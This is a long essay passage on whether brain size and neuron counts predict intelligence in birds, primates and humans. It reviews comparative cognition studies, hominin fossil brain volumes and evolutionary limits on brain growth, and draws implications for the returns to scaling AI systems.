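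Whales used to be the main argument against using the number of cortical neurons as a guide to ability. Published estimates indicated that some whales had more of these neurons than humans, and Caspar and colleagues had cited those estimates as evidence. They have now withdrawn the argument, because a new count from a northern minke whale suggests that the earlier figures were far too high. However, the new count comes from one whale's brain, and nobody has given a whale the tests that primates take.

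Crows show why brain mass is a poor guide to intelligence across distantly related groups. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, less than a twentieth of a chimpanzee's, yet ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows did as well as great apes on MacLean's cylinder task. Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that larger brains still went with better scores among birds. Birds pack their neurons very tightly, so crows are much closer to monkeys in the number of neurons in the pallium (the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds to the cortex) than in brain mass.

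Ravens and apes both get close to a perfect score on the cylinder task, even though a raven has only a little over a billion neurons in its pallium, several times fewer than a chimpanzee has in its cortex. The most likely explanation is that the task is too easy to tell them apart.

Parrots also have many pallial neurons, and they match apes and crows at waiting for a larger reward. But the four species in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* did much worse than crows on the cylinder task, and they improved quickly with practice. Either having many of these neurons doesn't always bring motor self-regulation, or the task measures it poorly.

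Neuron density is the weakest of the three candidates. It stays roughly constant across primates, so it can't by itself explain why marmosets and chimpanzees score differently. It still matters because it determines how many neurons fit into a brain of a given size.

Cortical neuron count seems to track intelligence best, but the evidence is thin. Caspar and colleagues call neuron counts a noisy predictor and describe the evidence as ambiguous even in primates. They know of only one study that combined direct neuron counts with statistics that account for shared ancestry, and it was about how often wild birds invent new ways of feeding. Using elephants to choose the measure is also somewhat circular, because people decided in advance which species should rank first.

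### What else comes with a larger brain

Even if the correlation within primates is real, additional brain tissue could contribute less to intelligence than the correlation suggests, because species with large brains differ from the rest in other ways. The comparison across AI model families has the same weakness.

Body size is the most obvious of these differences. Caspar and colleagues found that it explains around 90 percent of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons among primates, and they think some of those neurons probably serve the senses and movement. Lifespan is another difference. Van Schaik suggested in 2007 that larger animals benefit more from intelligence because they live longer, and so have more time to use what they learn and more changes to cope with. An ape that lives longer also has more years to learn.

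Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, tested whether the link between brain size and cognition is spurious. Experiments in which fish did as well as primates on some tests had lent support to that view. They found that primate brain size predicts body size most strongly, and predicts sensory abilities, control of movement and performance on cognitive tests about equally well. They concluded that the link with cognition is not spurious. But if brain size predicts a primate's senses and movements as well as it predicts its thinking, a good part of a larger brain may be doing something other than reasoning.

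Some small-brained primates also do better than their brain size would predict. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (2026), in discussing an extinct human relative with a small brain, mentions that lemurs have matched monkeys and apes on many tasks about objects and other animals. Brain size may matter less than MacLean's results suggest, or the tasks may be a poor measure of what the larger-brained animals can do.

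Breeding experiments get closer to changing only the brain. Researchers who bred guppies for larger and smaller brains found evidence that more neurons improved performance, but a study of laboratory mice found no such effect. Neither animal is a primate, so these experiments show little more than that the effect is possible.

### What doubling a brain adds

For the argument about superintelligence, the size of the gain from a larger brain matters as much as whether a correlation exists. Van Schaik and colleagues provide a slope from which that gain is easy to calculate. They used results from ManyPrimates, a collaboration that had tested 421 animals from 41 species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups and let the animal choose after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. Success correlated with brain mass, but EQ again did not predict it. Success also did not correlate with any of 11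 features of how the species live, including group size, diet and home range.

In the 11 species with at least ten animals tested, the best-fitting line was

proportion correct = 0.137 + 0.114 × ln(brain mass in grams)

Doubling brain mass adds 0.693 to its natural logarithm, which raises the score by 0.693 × 0.114 = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points (95 percent interval 5 to 10). A tenfold increase adds 26 points. With all 41 species the slope is nearly the same, but the interval for a doubling is much wider, from 1.5 to 10 points, because many species had only a few animals tested.

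The task was meant to test memory, but it may not measure only that. If it did, every species should do well with no delay, and small-brained species should fall behind as the delay grows. Instead, larger-brained species were already ahead with no delay, and all species declined at about the same rate. Van Schaik and colleagues suspect that larger-brained species do better mainly because they pay more attention when food is at stake.

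The table applies the formula to brains from 10 to 320 grams, roughly the range from a small monkey's to a small chimpanzee's. The last column uses a logistic scale like the one used for the AI capability index, after allowing for guessing, which would get an animal one in three answers right.

| Brain mass (grams) | Predicted correct choices | Gain from doubling (points) | Gain per added gram (points) | Gain from doubling (logistic units) |
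|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | – | – | – |
| 20 | 48% | 7.9 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 56% | 7.9 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 64% | 7.9 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 72% | 7.9 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 320 | 79% | 7.9 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of brain mass, which makes the gain per gram fall by half with every doubling of brain mass. The halving therefore doesn't show by itself that returns diminish. They had a good reason to use the logarithm, because on an ordinary scale most of the monkeys would crowd into one corner of the chart. To show that returns diminish, they would have to show that the logarithm fits better than the alternatives, including a straight line in plain brain mass, and 11 species are very few for that.

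The limits of the test make this harder still. The line passes through 33 percent, the score from guessing, at a brain size of 5.6 grams and would reach 100 percent at about 1,940 grams, so it can't continue beyond either point. Scores would have to flatten near the top even if the underlying ability kept growing in direct proportion to brain size.

On the logistic scale, the gain from each doubling of brain size shrinks at first, levels off, and then begins to grow. One more doubling, to 640 grams, would add 0.64 units, although no living primate except humans has a brain that large. In the middle of the range, each doubling multiplies the odds that an animal knows where the food is by 1.6 or 1.7, which is not far from proportional. The same fitted line can therefore show steeply diminishing returns or fairly strong ones, depending on how researchers measure ability.

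The older pooled experiments can't settle the question because they rank the genera without measuring how much better one did than another. A better test would combine many tasks on a single scale, as the capability index does for AI models. It would include tasks easy enough for small-brained species to score above chance and tasks hard enough that apes wouldn't get perfect scores.

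## How much of the difference between chimpanzees and humans comes from brain size?

The trend across primates isn't enough by itself to show how much of the difference between chimpanzees and humans comes from brain size, because no living primate has a brain between a gorilla's and a human's in size. Researchers have to infer the effect of size from one large gap in achievement. Humans may achieve more because they have more of the same kind of brain, because their brains are better organised, or because they can build on what other people have already learned. Each explanation implies a different estimate of how much a larger brain helps.

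### The ratio of resources

The human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has about three times as many neurons. The difference in cortical neurons is smaller. *The elephant brain in numbers* puts the chimpanzee cortex at about 8 billion neurons, half the usual human figure of 16 billion, and *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* also gives a roughly twofold difference between humans and other great apes. If the number of cortical neurons is the best guide to ability, humans are only one doubling ahead of chimpanzees.

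These numbers are uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and within each study the highest count was about double the lowest. Dividing those averages by 8 billion for chimpanzees gives ratios from 1.3 to 2.6. The total of 86 billion neurons for the whole human brain is also disputed. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone really knows the number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure and the counting method he had helped to develop.

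Humans also spend longer learning before adulthood than chimpanzees do. Wild chimpanzees usually have their first infant at about 14, and women in hunter-gatherer societies at 19 or 20, so human childhood lasts roughly 1.4 times as long.

| Resource | Human-to-chimpanzee ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 3 to 4 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| Total neurons | 3.1 | 0.49 |
| Cortical neurons | 2 | 0.30 |
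| Years before adulthood | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| Total neurons × years | 4.3 | 0.63 |

The last row is a crude measure of how much learning a brain does while it grows up, assuming every neuron contributes equally each year. Even by this measure, humans and chimpanzees differ by well under one order of magnitude.

### More of the same brain

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that the difference comes from scale. In their account, people have more information capacity, which is the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between its parts. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human thought to one special ability such as grammar or inferring what others are thinking, because apes manage simple versions of most of these abilities and people also outdo apes on tasks that require none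 of them.

Some of the evidence comes from how fast animals learn arbitrary rules. In one experiment, the animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Monkeys needed 3,508 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and chimpanzees needed 2,208. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. Cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800. People are unlikely to have evolved a special instinct for wooden objects, so the difference probably reflects learning in general.

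Memory for sequences shows similar gaps. In a meta-analysis of 108 experiments on 14 species, people needed far fewer trials than other animals to reach the same level. Macaques took 400 trials to tell sequences apart with 90 percent accuracy, and people took 30. When tapping a series of locations in order, baboons consistently beat chance with three or four items, and people did so with up to six. Chimpanzees can come much closer to people. After a year of practice, they recalled the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did, and with six numerals they scored 65 percent, compared with 80 percent for people.

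Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a difference of one or two items in memory could help explain human achievements such as cities and poetry, because it can determine whether a mind is able to find a rule at all. For example, it takes all four letters of ABAB to see that a pair is repeating, so a learner who can hold only three items in memory will never notice. They tested the idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest rule that would generate a sequence. For short sequences, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could do no better than memorise it. Rules became useful once the model could hold more than four or five items. Analogies such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also require holding four things in mind at once.

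They see the same limit in a study that compared a bonobo with a two-year-old child who had similar experience of language. Over nine months the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, but he had trouble when asked to give someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes, which required keeping two objects and a person in mind.

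If scale explains these results, the returns to brain size were steep. Chimpanzees needed 11 times as many trials as the younger children to learn the odd-one-out rule. Humans have three times as many neurons, so to produce that difference, learning speed would have to rise slightly faster than the square of the number of neurons. If only cortical neurons count, it would have to rise faster than the cube of their number.

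Part of the difference probably comes from language, though. Three-year-olds can already talk, and knowing the word "different" gives them an advantage in comparing relations. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees also do better at this once they have learned symbols for "same" and "different". Much of their other evidence compares people with monkeys, rats and pigeons, so it is of little use for explaining the difference between chimpanzees and humans. They attribute humans' extra capacity largely to more densely packed neurons, but density is about the same across primates, so a greater number of neurons would fit their argument better.

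### Better organisation

Yudkowsky argues that brain size can't explain most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution can change something as simple as the size of an organ quickly when selection is strong. He reasons that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. He therefore attributes most of the difference to algorithms, the methods by which a brain learns and processes information.

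The premise that genes can easily make brains larger has some support. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation may have contributed to the large human brain by prolonging growth before birth. But larger brains need more food every day, so our ancestors' brains could have grown slowly even if size alone would have made them cleverer. The slow pace is therefore weaker evidence for better algorithms than Yudkowsky thinks.

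Anatomists have looked directly for reorganisation, especially in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead associated with planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old estimate that this region makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. But the region holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, according to *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016). The human cortex also matches that of other great apes in its layers and in the proportions of different cells within them.

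Semendeferi et al. (2011), in *Spatial organization of neurons*, compared humans with apes and found finer differences at the very front of the brain. They concluded that human evolution probably brought more and wider minicolumns (vertical groups of neurons) there, with more room for connections between cells. Overall, the human cortex looks like an enlarged ape cortex with some local changes. Humans could still have better algorithms, because two brains with the same layers and cell types could learn by different rules.

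Yudkowsky thinks brain size did matter. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent, and additional thinking brought little advantage or additional neurons added little thinking, we would expect the brain to shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. He infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable, just as more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light, which economists call the Jevons paradox. The inference is reasonable, although a richer diet could also have led to larger brains by making them easier to feed.

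He cites the same history as evidence that greater intelligence does not always need exponentially more hardware. Returns could still be logarithmic for any one algorithm, with each better algorithm producing more intelligence from the same hardware.

If algorithms and size increase each other's value, it is also hard to say how much each contributed. Yudkowsky compares this to a company that can spend $1 million to improve all its processes by 1 percent, which would be a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. Suppose, for illustration, that ability equals size multiplied by efficiency, and that both rise from 1 to 3. Ability then rises from 1 to 9, a gain of 8. Tripling either one alone would have added only 2, so the other 4 comes from having both, and no amount of fossil evidence could show how to divide that 4 between them.

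### Language and accumulated culture

Joseph Henrich, a biological anthropologist at Harvard, thinks researchers give individual brains too much credit. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he attributes human brilliance to sharing information in communities and across generations. The paper *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) goes further and denies that human brilliance comes from innate brainpower or raw computational capacity.

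The best-known test of this idea, reported in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), compared apes with children too young to have been to school. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and included following a reward as cups changed places. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, using a pointing gesture to find food, and working out what someone was trying to do. The children should have done better on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if humans evolved special skills for learning from others.

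| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

A child of that age already has most of an adult's brain volume and more than twice a chimpanzee's, yet the children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural explanation and no support for the one based on general intelligence.

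The tie between chimpanzees and children is less solid than the averages suggest. The causality score combines four tasks, one of which was a single trial in which the subject had to use a stick to reach a reward. In that trial, 74 percent of chimpanzees succeeded and 23 percent of children did. The children were ahead on the other three tasks, and without the stick trial they would have averaged 80 percent on causality, against 63 percent for the chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this pattern and suggest that people may have a general talent for understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

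Age also makes the comparison harder, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and had had four times as long as the children to learn how objects behave. Testing older children would have removed that advantage, but they would also have learned more language and had more schooling.

In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which scored about as well as the apes overall. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only on space and causality, and the causality gap came mainly from the stick trial, which no monkey passed. The macaques did better than the chimpanzees on theory of mind. Schmitt and colleagues see this as evidence against a simple link between brain size and intelligence, but they also suspect that some tasks were too easy and others too hard to distinguish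 the species. Macaques and baboons have well under half as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. If scores on these tasks barely reflect that difference, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence about how much a larger brain helps.

A deeper objection is that culture depends on what individuals can learn. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that learning by watching is demanding because the learner has to follow at someone else's pace. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one- or two-stage solutions to a puzzle box, but only children, aged three and four, copied a three-stage solution. Low scores on social learning could therefore reflect limited capacity as well as the lack of a special social skill. Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra in a million years, even if engineers could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee's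 brain to another's.

A simple model shows how a modest difference between individuals could lead to a huge difference in achievement. Suppose each generation discovers *d* new skills and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it knows. The stock of skills then settles at

*d* / (1 − *r*)

If each generation passes on half of what it knows (*r* = 0.5), the group ends up with twice what one generation could discover. It ends up with ten times as much if *r* is 0.9, and a hundred times as much if *r* is 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 makes people only 10 percent better at passing on what they know, but it multiplies the group's knowledge by ten. So a somewhat larger brain could have been essential to human technology, even though humans exceed chimpanzees by far more in technology than in individual intelligence.

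The evidence suggests that people needed both the brain and the culture. The bonobo had years of human language around him and still fell far short of a child. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. If removing either one would remove most of the gap, their shares could add up to well over 100 percent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises a similar possibility about mental abilities, that people stand out for having them in combination even if other species have each one.

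### Whether the gain can happen again

If the main change was that people became able to accumulate knowledge, it may have been a one-time gain, as Vinding argues about language. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed such a threshold, but asks how far past it they are. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing. AI systems might copy whole skills to each other, and could run thousands of copies of their best researcher. Humans could be 1 percent of the way past the threshold, with most of the benefit still to come.

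Yudkowsky also replies that the first 1 percent of sharing might matter more than the other 99. A thousand minds that share a little could outdo a hundred million that share nothing, but even with perfect sharing they might still lose to a hundred million that share a little. By contrast, in the simple model above, raising *r* from 0 to 0.01 adds almost nothing, and most of the gain comes as *r* gets close to 1. The answer depends on how knowledge builds up in practice, and one species' history can't settle that. Yudkowsky does mention the printing press as a difficulty for anyone who thinks the gains from communication were over once people could speak and write, because the industrial revolution came after it.

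Another possible threshold is generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there is nothing further to gain. This resembles the computer science result that a very simple computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky finds this argument much weaker, because a patient person who could not grasp linear algebra could still imitate a great mathematician's brain by following rules on an endless paper tape, and would understand no more linear algebra afterward.

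Cantlon and Piantadosi's work supports him here, because people have capacity limits too. Few people can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", even though its clauses are nested only two deep. A mind with more capacity might find patterns that no person can hold in mind. It is unclear how useful those patterns would be, and people can get around some of their limits by writing things down.

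### What each explanation implies about a larger brain

Developers train language models on human writing, so the models start with much of what human culture has accumulated. The most important question for AI is therefore how much a larger brain adds when culture is already available. The comparison between the bonobo and the child comes close to testing this. The difference between them was large, but their brains differed in organisation as well as size.

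A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the answer. Call the gap in individual ability between a chimpanzee and a human *G*, and let *s* be the share of it that brain size explains, leaving aside the problem that shares may not add up neatly. If returns are logarithmic,

gain per tenfold = *s* × *G* / log(ratio of neurons)

| Share explained by size (*s*) | Gain per tenfold, using total neurons | Gain per tenfold, using cortical neurons |
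|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 *G* | 3.3 *G* |
| 30% | 0.6 *G* | 1.0 *G* |
| 10% | 0.2 *G* | 0.3 *G* |

If scale explains the whole difference, each tenfold increase in scale produces a gain at least twice as large as the gap between chimpanzees and people. If culture explains most of it, a larger brain added little by itself, and much of the apparent return to brainpower was a gain that AI systems inherit from their training text and can't make again. If better brain organisation explains most of it, size again added little by itself, but developers might repeat the gain by finding better methods.

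Even if brain size, measured by total neurons, explains only 10 percent of the gap in individual ability between a chimpanzee and a person, increasing it by six orders of magnitude would add 1.2 *G*, slightly more than the whole gap.

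## Did human brains stop growing because the returns ran out?

One might argue that evolution would have kept enlarging the human brain if a larger one had kept helping, so its current size is roughly where the returns fade. That would weaken the argument from chimpanzees. The step from apes to people might have brought a large gain, but further growth would add little.

But natural selection stops enlarging an organ once further growth would reduce fitness more than it would increase it, even if a larger organ would be more useful. Suppose a brain with *n* neurons increases fitness by *b* × ln(*n*), while supporting each neuron reduces it by *c*. The next neuron then adds about *b*/*n*, which equals *c* when *n* = *b*/*c*, so growth stops there even though the benefit is still rising. Growth would also stop if every neuron added the same benefit but the losses came to rise faster than the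 gains. So without more information, we can't tell whether brains stopped growing because the returns diminished or because the losses became too large.

### Food, childhood and birth

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight and uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. The brain's share of resting energy is usually 3 to 4 percent in mammals and about 8 percent in monkeys and apes, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

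*The atlas of StW 573 and the late emergence* gives slightly higher figures, 27.0 percent for people and 9.7 percent for chimpanzees. At the metabolic rates in the same paper, their brains use about 420 and 133 kilocalories a day. The human brain therefore uses 3.2 times as much energy for about three times as many neurons, so energy use per neuron hardly changes. But humans don't have an unusually high resting metabolism, so a larger brain has to take energy from other uses. As the brain grows, it may first take calories the body can easily spare, then calories needed badly elsewhere, such as in the immune system.

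The brain uses a larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. Estimates of its share of resting energy in newborns range from 65 to 87 percent. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* uses brain scans to estimate that demand peaks in childhood, at 66 percent of resting metabolism and 43 percent of a child's daily energy needs. The body grows most slowly when the brain uses the most energy, which supports the idea that human childhood is long because the brain leaves little energy for growth. Growing up slowly also delays reproduction.

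Larger brains also make birth harder. A newborn's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, but walking upright favours a compact pelvis, a conflict that anthropologists call the obstetrical dilemma. Human newborns have at most 30 percent of their adult brain mass, compared with 40 to 65 percent in great apes, according to *There is an obstetrical dilemma*. The pelvis may not be the reason for this difference, because a mother's energy supply could also limit how large a baby grows before birth. *Take it to the limit* describes the question as unresolved.

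The pelvis is unlikely to be a fixed barrier to larger heads. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, compared newborn heads with birth canals across primates. Humans had the tightest fit of any ape, but several other primates had a tighter one, and in squirrel monkeys the head is larger than the canal. Birth is riskier for these monkeys as a result, and 16 percent of infants in one captive colony were stillborn. Women's birth canals also vary in width, and part of the variation is heritable. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* cites a large British study in which wider canals were associated with slower walking and more arthritis of the hip, and narrower ones with more obstructed labour. Selection could probably have made room for larger heads, though with some harm to health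 or mobility.

### Wiring and delay

A larger brain needs more energy and makes birth harder. Wiring can also limit how much the extra neurons add, because a neuron contributes little if it can't communicate with the others. If every neuron had a direct link to every other, doubling the neurons would roughly quadruple the links, and no brain has room for that. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 primate species whose brains covered a 350-fold range in size. Larger brains had sparser long-range connections, and signals had to pass through more intermediate regions.

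Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, can speed them up, but doubling the width of an uninsulated axon doubles its energy use and makes it only about 40 percent faster. In axons with a fatty insulating layer, speed rises in proportion to width. Thickening all the axons would enlarge the brain catastrophically, according to *The brain timewise*. Mammals thicken only a few, which keeps the fastest signals between the two halves of the brain under 5 milliseconds in every species, while the slowest in humans take about 300 milliseconds.

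Making neurons smaller would shorten the distances, but they are already close to a limit. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to signal reliably at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. Tiny valves produce an axon's signals, and an axon that thin has so few of them that one opening by accident can set off a false signal.

Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how neurons carry information, told Scientific American that a law of diminishing returns to adding brain cells is "very likely". Sparse wiring is a good reason to agree. But neither he nor the article gives a curve, and the returns could diminish much faster or much more slowly than logarithmic returns do. Some of the worst wiring problems also affect primates less, because primate species with larger brains have neurons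 that are hardly any larger. By contrast, a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh 45 kilograms.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky argues that returns were not diminishing sharply, because brains grew rather than shrank as they became more efficient. His argument assumes that the species was near equilibrium, so that an extra unit of energy should help reproduction about as much in the brain as in, say, the immune system. If better algorithms had made extra brain tissue less useful than other uses of that energy, selection would have moved the energy elsewhere.

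The formula from the start of this section makes "sharply" precise. Let *e* be efficiency, the amount of thinking each neuron does, so that total thinking is *e* × *n*. The table shows how doubling efficiency, with nothing else changed, affects the best brain size.

| Benefit of thinking | Best brain size after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| None beyond a fixed amount | Half as large |
| *b* × ln(*e* × *n*) | Unchanged |
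| *b* × √(*e* × *n*) | Twice as large |

Logarithmic returns are the dividing line between cases where greater efficiency favors larger brains and cases where it favors smaller ones. With logarithmic returns, doubling efficiency adds the same benefit to a brain of any size, so it favors neither. If better algorithms only multiplied the work done by each neuron, and brains grew as a result, the returns must have diminished more slowly than a logarithm.

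That conclusion is too strong, because other things also changed. With logarithmic returns, the best size is *b*/*c*, which quadruples if thinking becomes four times as valuable relative to the resources it uses. Richer food could have made those resources easier to get. Tools, language and cleverer rivals could have made thinking more valuable. Better algorithms might also have increased *b*, so that each doubling of the brain added more. Yudkowsky accepts that we can learn very little about the actual curve from this history. But his argument does rule out the simplest opposing view, that thinking stopped being worth much early on and nothing later changed that.

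### More thinking and more children

Selection rewards a larger brain only through reproduction, which involves two returns:

gain in offspring per gram of brain = (gain in ability per gram) × (gain in offspring per unit of ability)

Human brains could have stopped growing because each extra gram added too little ability, or because extra ability led to too few additional offspring. Only the first matters for the argument about AI. An animal that can already outwit every deer it hunts gets no more meat by becoming smarter. Nor does high intelligence guarantee many children. The mathematician John von Neumann had one child, though many of his colleagues considered him the most intelligent person they had met.

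A computer model by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, shows how much the two returns can differ. The simulated females divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body, and their brains learn skills for getting food. An adult's skill is proportional to the size of her brain, so the gain in ability per gram never falls, but each additional skill brings in less extra food than the one before. When the extra food fell off quickly, brains stayed small. Brains grew to human size and then stopped when the females faced more problems that they had to solve alone and the extra food fell off slowly, perhaps because culture gave skilled adults more to learn.

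The model shows that brains can stop growing at human size without any diminishing returns in ability, but it is not a history of human evolution. Its assumptions make skill proportional to brain size, and the researchers tuned several settings to match real brain and body sizes. For *Homo habilis*, an early human species, the simulated brain swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before reaching the right size, which the researchers consider unlikely.

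It also raises a problem for arguments, including Yudkowsky's, that assume brain size reached an equilibrium. In the model, brain size has no direct effect on survival or fertility. It increases because the genes that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of mature egg follicles. Near the end of the modeled evolution, slightly smaller brains would have improved reproduction, but they did not evolve. If real brains evolved in a similar way, their size need not be the point where benefits and costs balance.

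### Brain size in the fossil record

Skulls preserve the brain's volume but not its wiring or number of neurons. The table uses averages from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). The Pleistocene ended about 11,700 years ago.

| Species | Average volume (ml) | Skulls | Ratio to chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 405 | – | 1.0 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 4 | 1.1 |
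| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 6 | 1.5 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 959 | 15 | 2.4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 25 | 3.5 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | 1,499 | 29 | 3.7 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | 1,330 | over 500 | 3.3 |

Researchers disagree about how steadily hominin brains grew. Tattersall and colleagues describe the growth as episodic and irregular, and think it happened separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body size, and found that brains grew gradually within species, faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. If they are right, growth was speeding up when brains were already about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which would be unexpected if the returns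 had been declining all along.

Yudkowsky adds an argument from the mathematics of mutations. A mutation that increases its carriers' offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to a whole population of size *N*, which takes about 2 × ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.3 percent advantage has a 0.6 percent chance and takes nearly 9,000. If each improvement to the brain had become nearly worthless, evolution would have become extremely slow. This argument only limits how small the gains in offspring could have been, and Yudkowsky notes that tiny gains in ability could have brought large gains in offspring if people competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest.

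Brain growth in our own species seems to have stopped long ago. *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) reports no trend in *Homo sapiens* from 300,000 years ago to the end of the Pleistocene, which is hard to reconcile with Püschel and colleagues' finding of rapid growth within the species. It also gives average brain sizes of 1,458 cubic centimetres for Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* and 1,459 for late Neanderthals, both about a tenth larger than today's average. Mothers gave birth to people with these larger brains and their groups fed them, so today's average can't be the largest a human body can support. Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in recent times. That is consistent with diminishing returns to brain size, but equally consistent with larger brains becoming harder to support or ability having less effect on how many children people had.

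Whether brains have shrunk since then is disputed. In 2021 DeSilva and three colleagues dated a decrease to about 3,000 years ago, and suggested that people no longer needed such large brains once complex societies could store knowledge for them. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that 578 of the 987 skulls came from the last hundred years and only 23 from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they averaged the skulls within each century, the decrease disappeared. The 2023 paper replies that this averaging gives a single skull from one century as much weight as hundreds from another. It compares Pleistocene skulls with several large modern collections and finds a drop of 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, or about 7 to 10 percent.

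The drop seems better supported than its date, because it doesn't depend on the few skulls from the centuries in between. But it is weak evidence about returns to ability. People's bodies also became smaller over the same period, which may explain part of the drop. And if DeSilva and colleagues are right about the cause, people had less need for large brains because they could rely on other people's knowledge, at a time when human societies were achieving more than ever.

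### Which limits apply to computers

A human brain has to fit through the mother's pelvis at birth, and a child has to grow a body while learning. AI has no real equivalent of either constraint.

Energy does constrain AI, but the budget is very different. The brain uses 420 kilocalories a day, or about 20 watts, and our ancestors had to gather all of that as food. A developer can buy as much power as it can pay for and the grid can deliver. Chips also have physical limits, since the trade-off between size, noise and energy that Laughlin found in axons affects transistors too. But engineers can design a new kind of chip, whereas evolution has to modify existing parts.

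Wiring has the closest equivalent in AI. Developers spread large models across many chips that must constantly exchange results, and chips sit idle while they wait for data, so doubling the number of chips usually less than doubles the useful work. Signal travel time is much less of a problem than it is in brains. Light in an optical fibre travels about 1,000 kilometres in the 5 milliseconds that the fastest signals need to cross a brain. Neurons fire only about 100 times a second, which limits a brain to about 100 consecutive steps per second, while a processor can perform billions.

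Developers will also stop adding compute when the next chip costs more than it earns, which could happen while ability is still rising.

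## What do differences in brain size among people show?

Brain size also varies among people, who have nearly the same genes and can all take the same IQ test. Comparing people therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of brain size than comparing species does.

### The correlation with IQ

Researchers describe the link between brain size and IQ as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If the correlation is 0.3, people whose brains are one standard deviation (SD) larger than average will have an average IQ 0.3 SDs, or 4.5 points, above that of the population.

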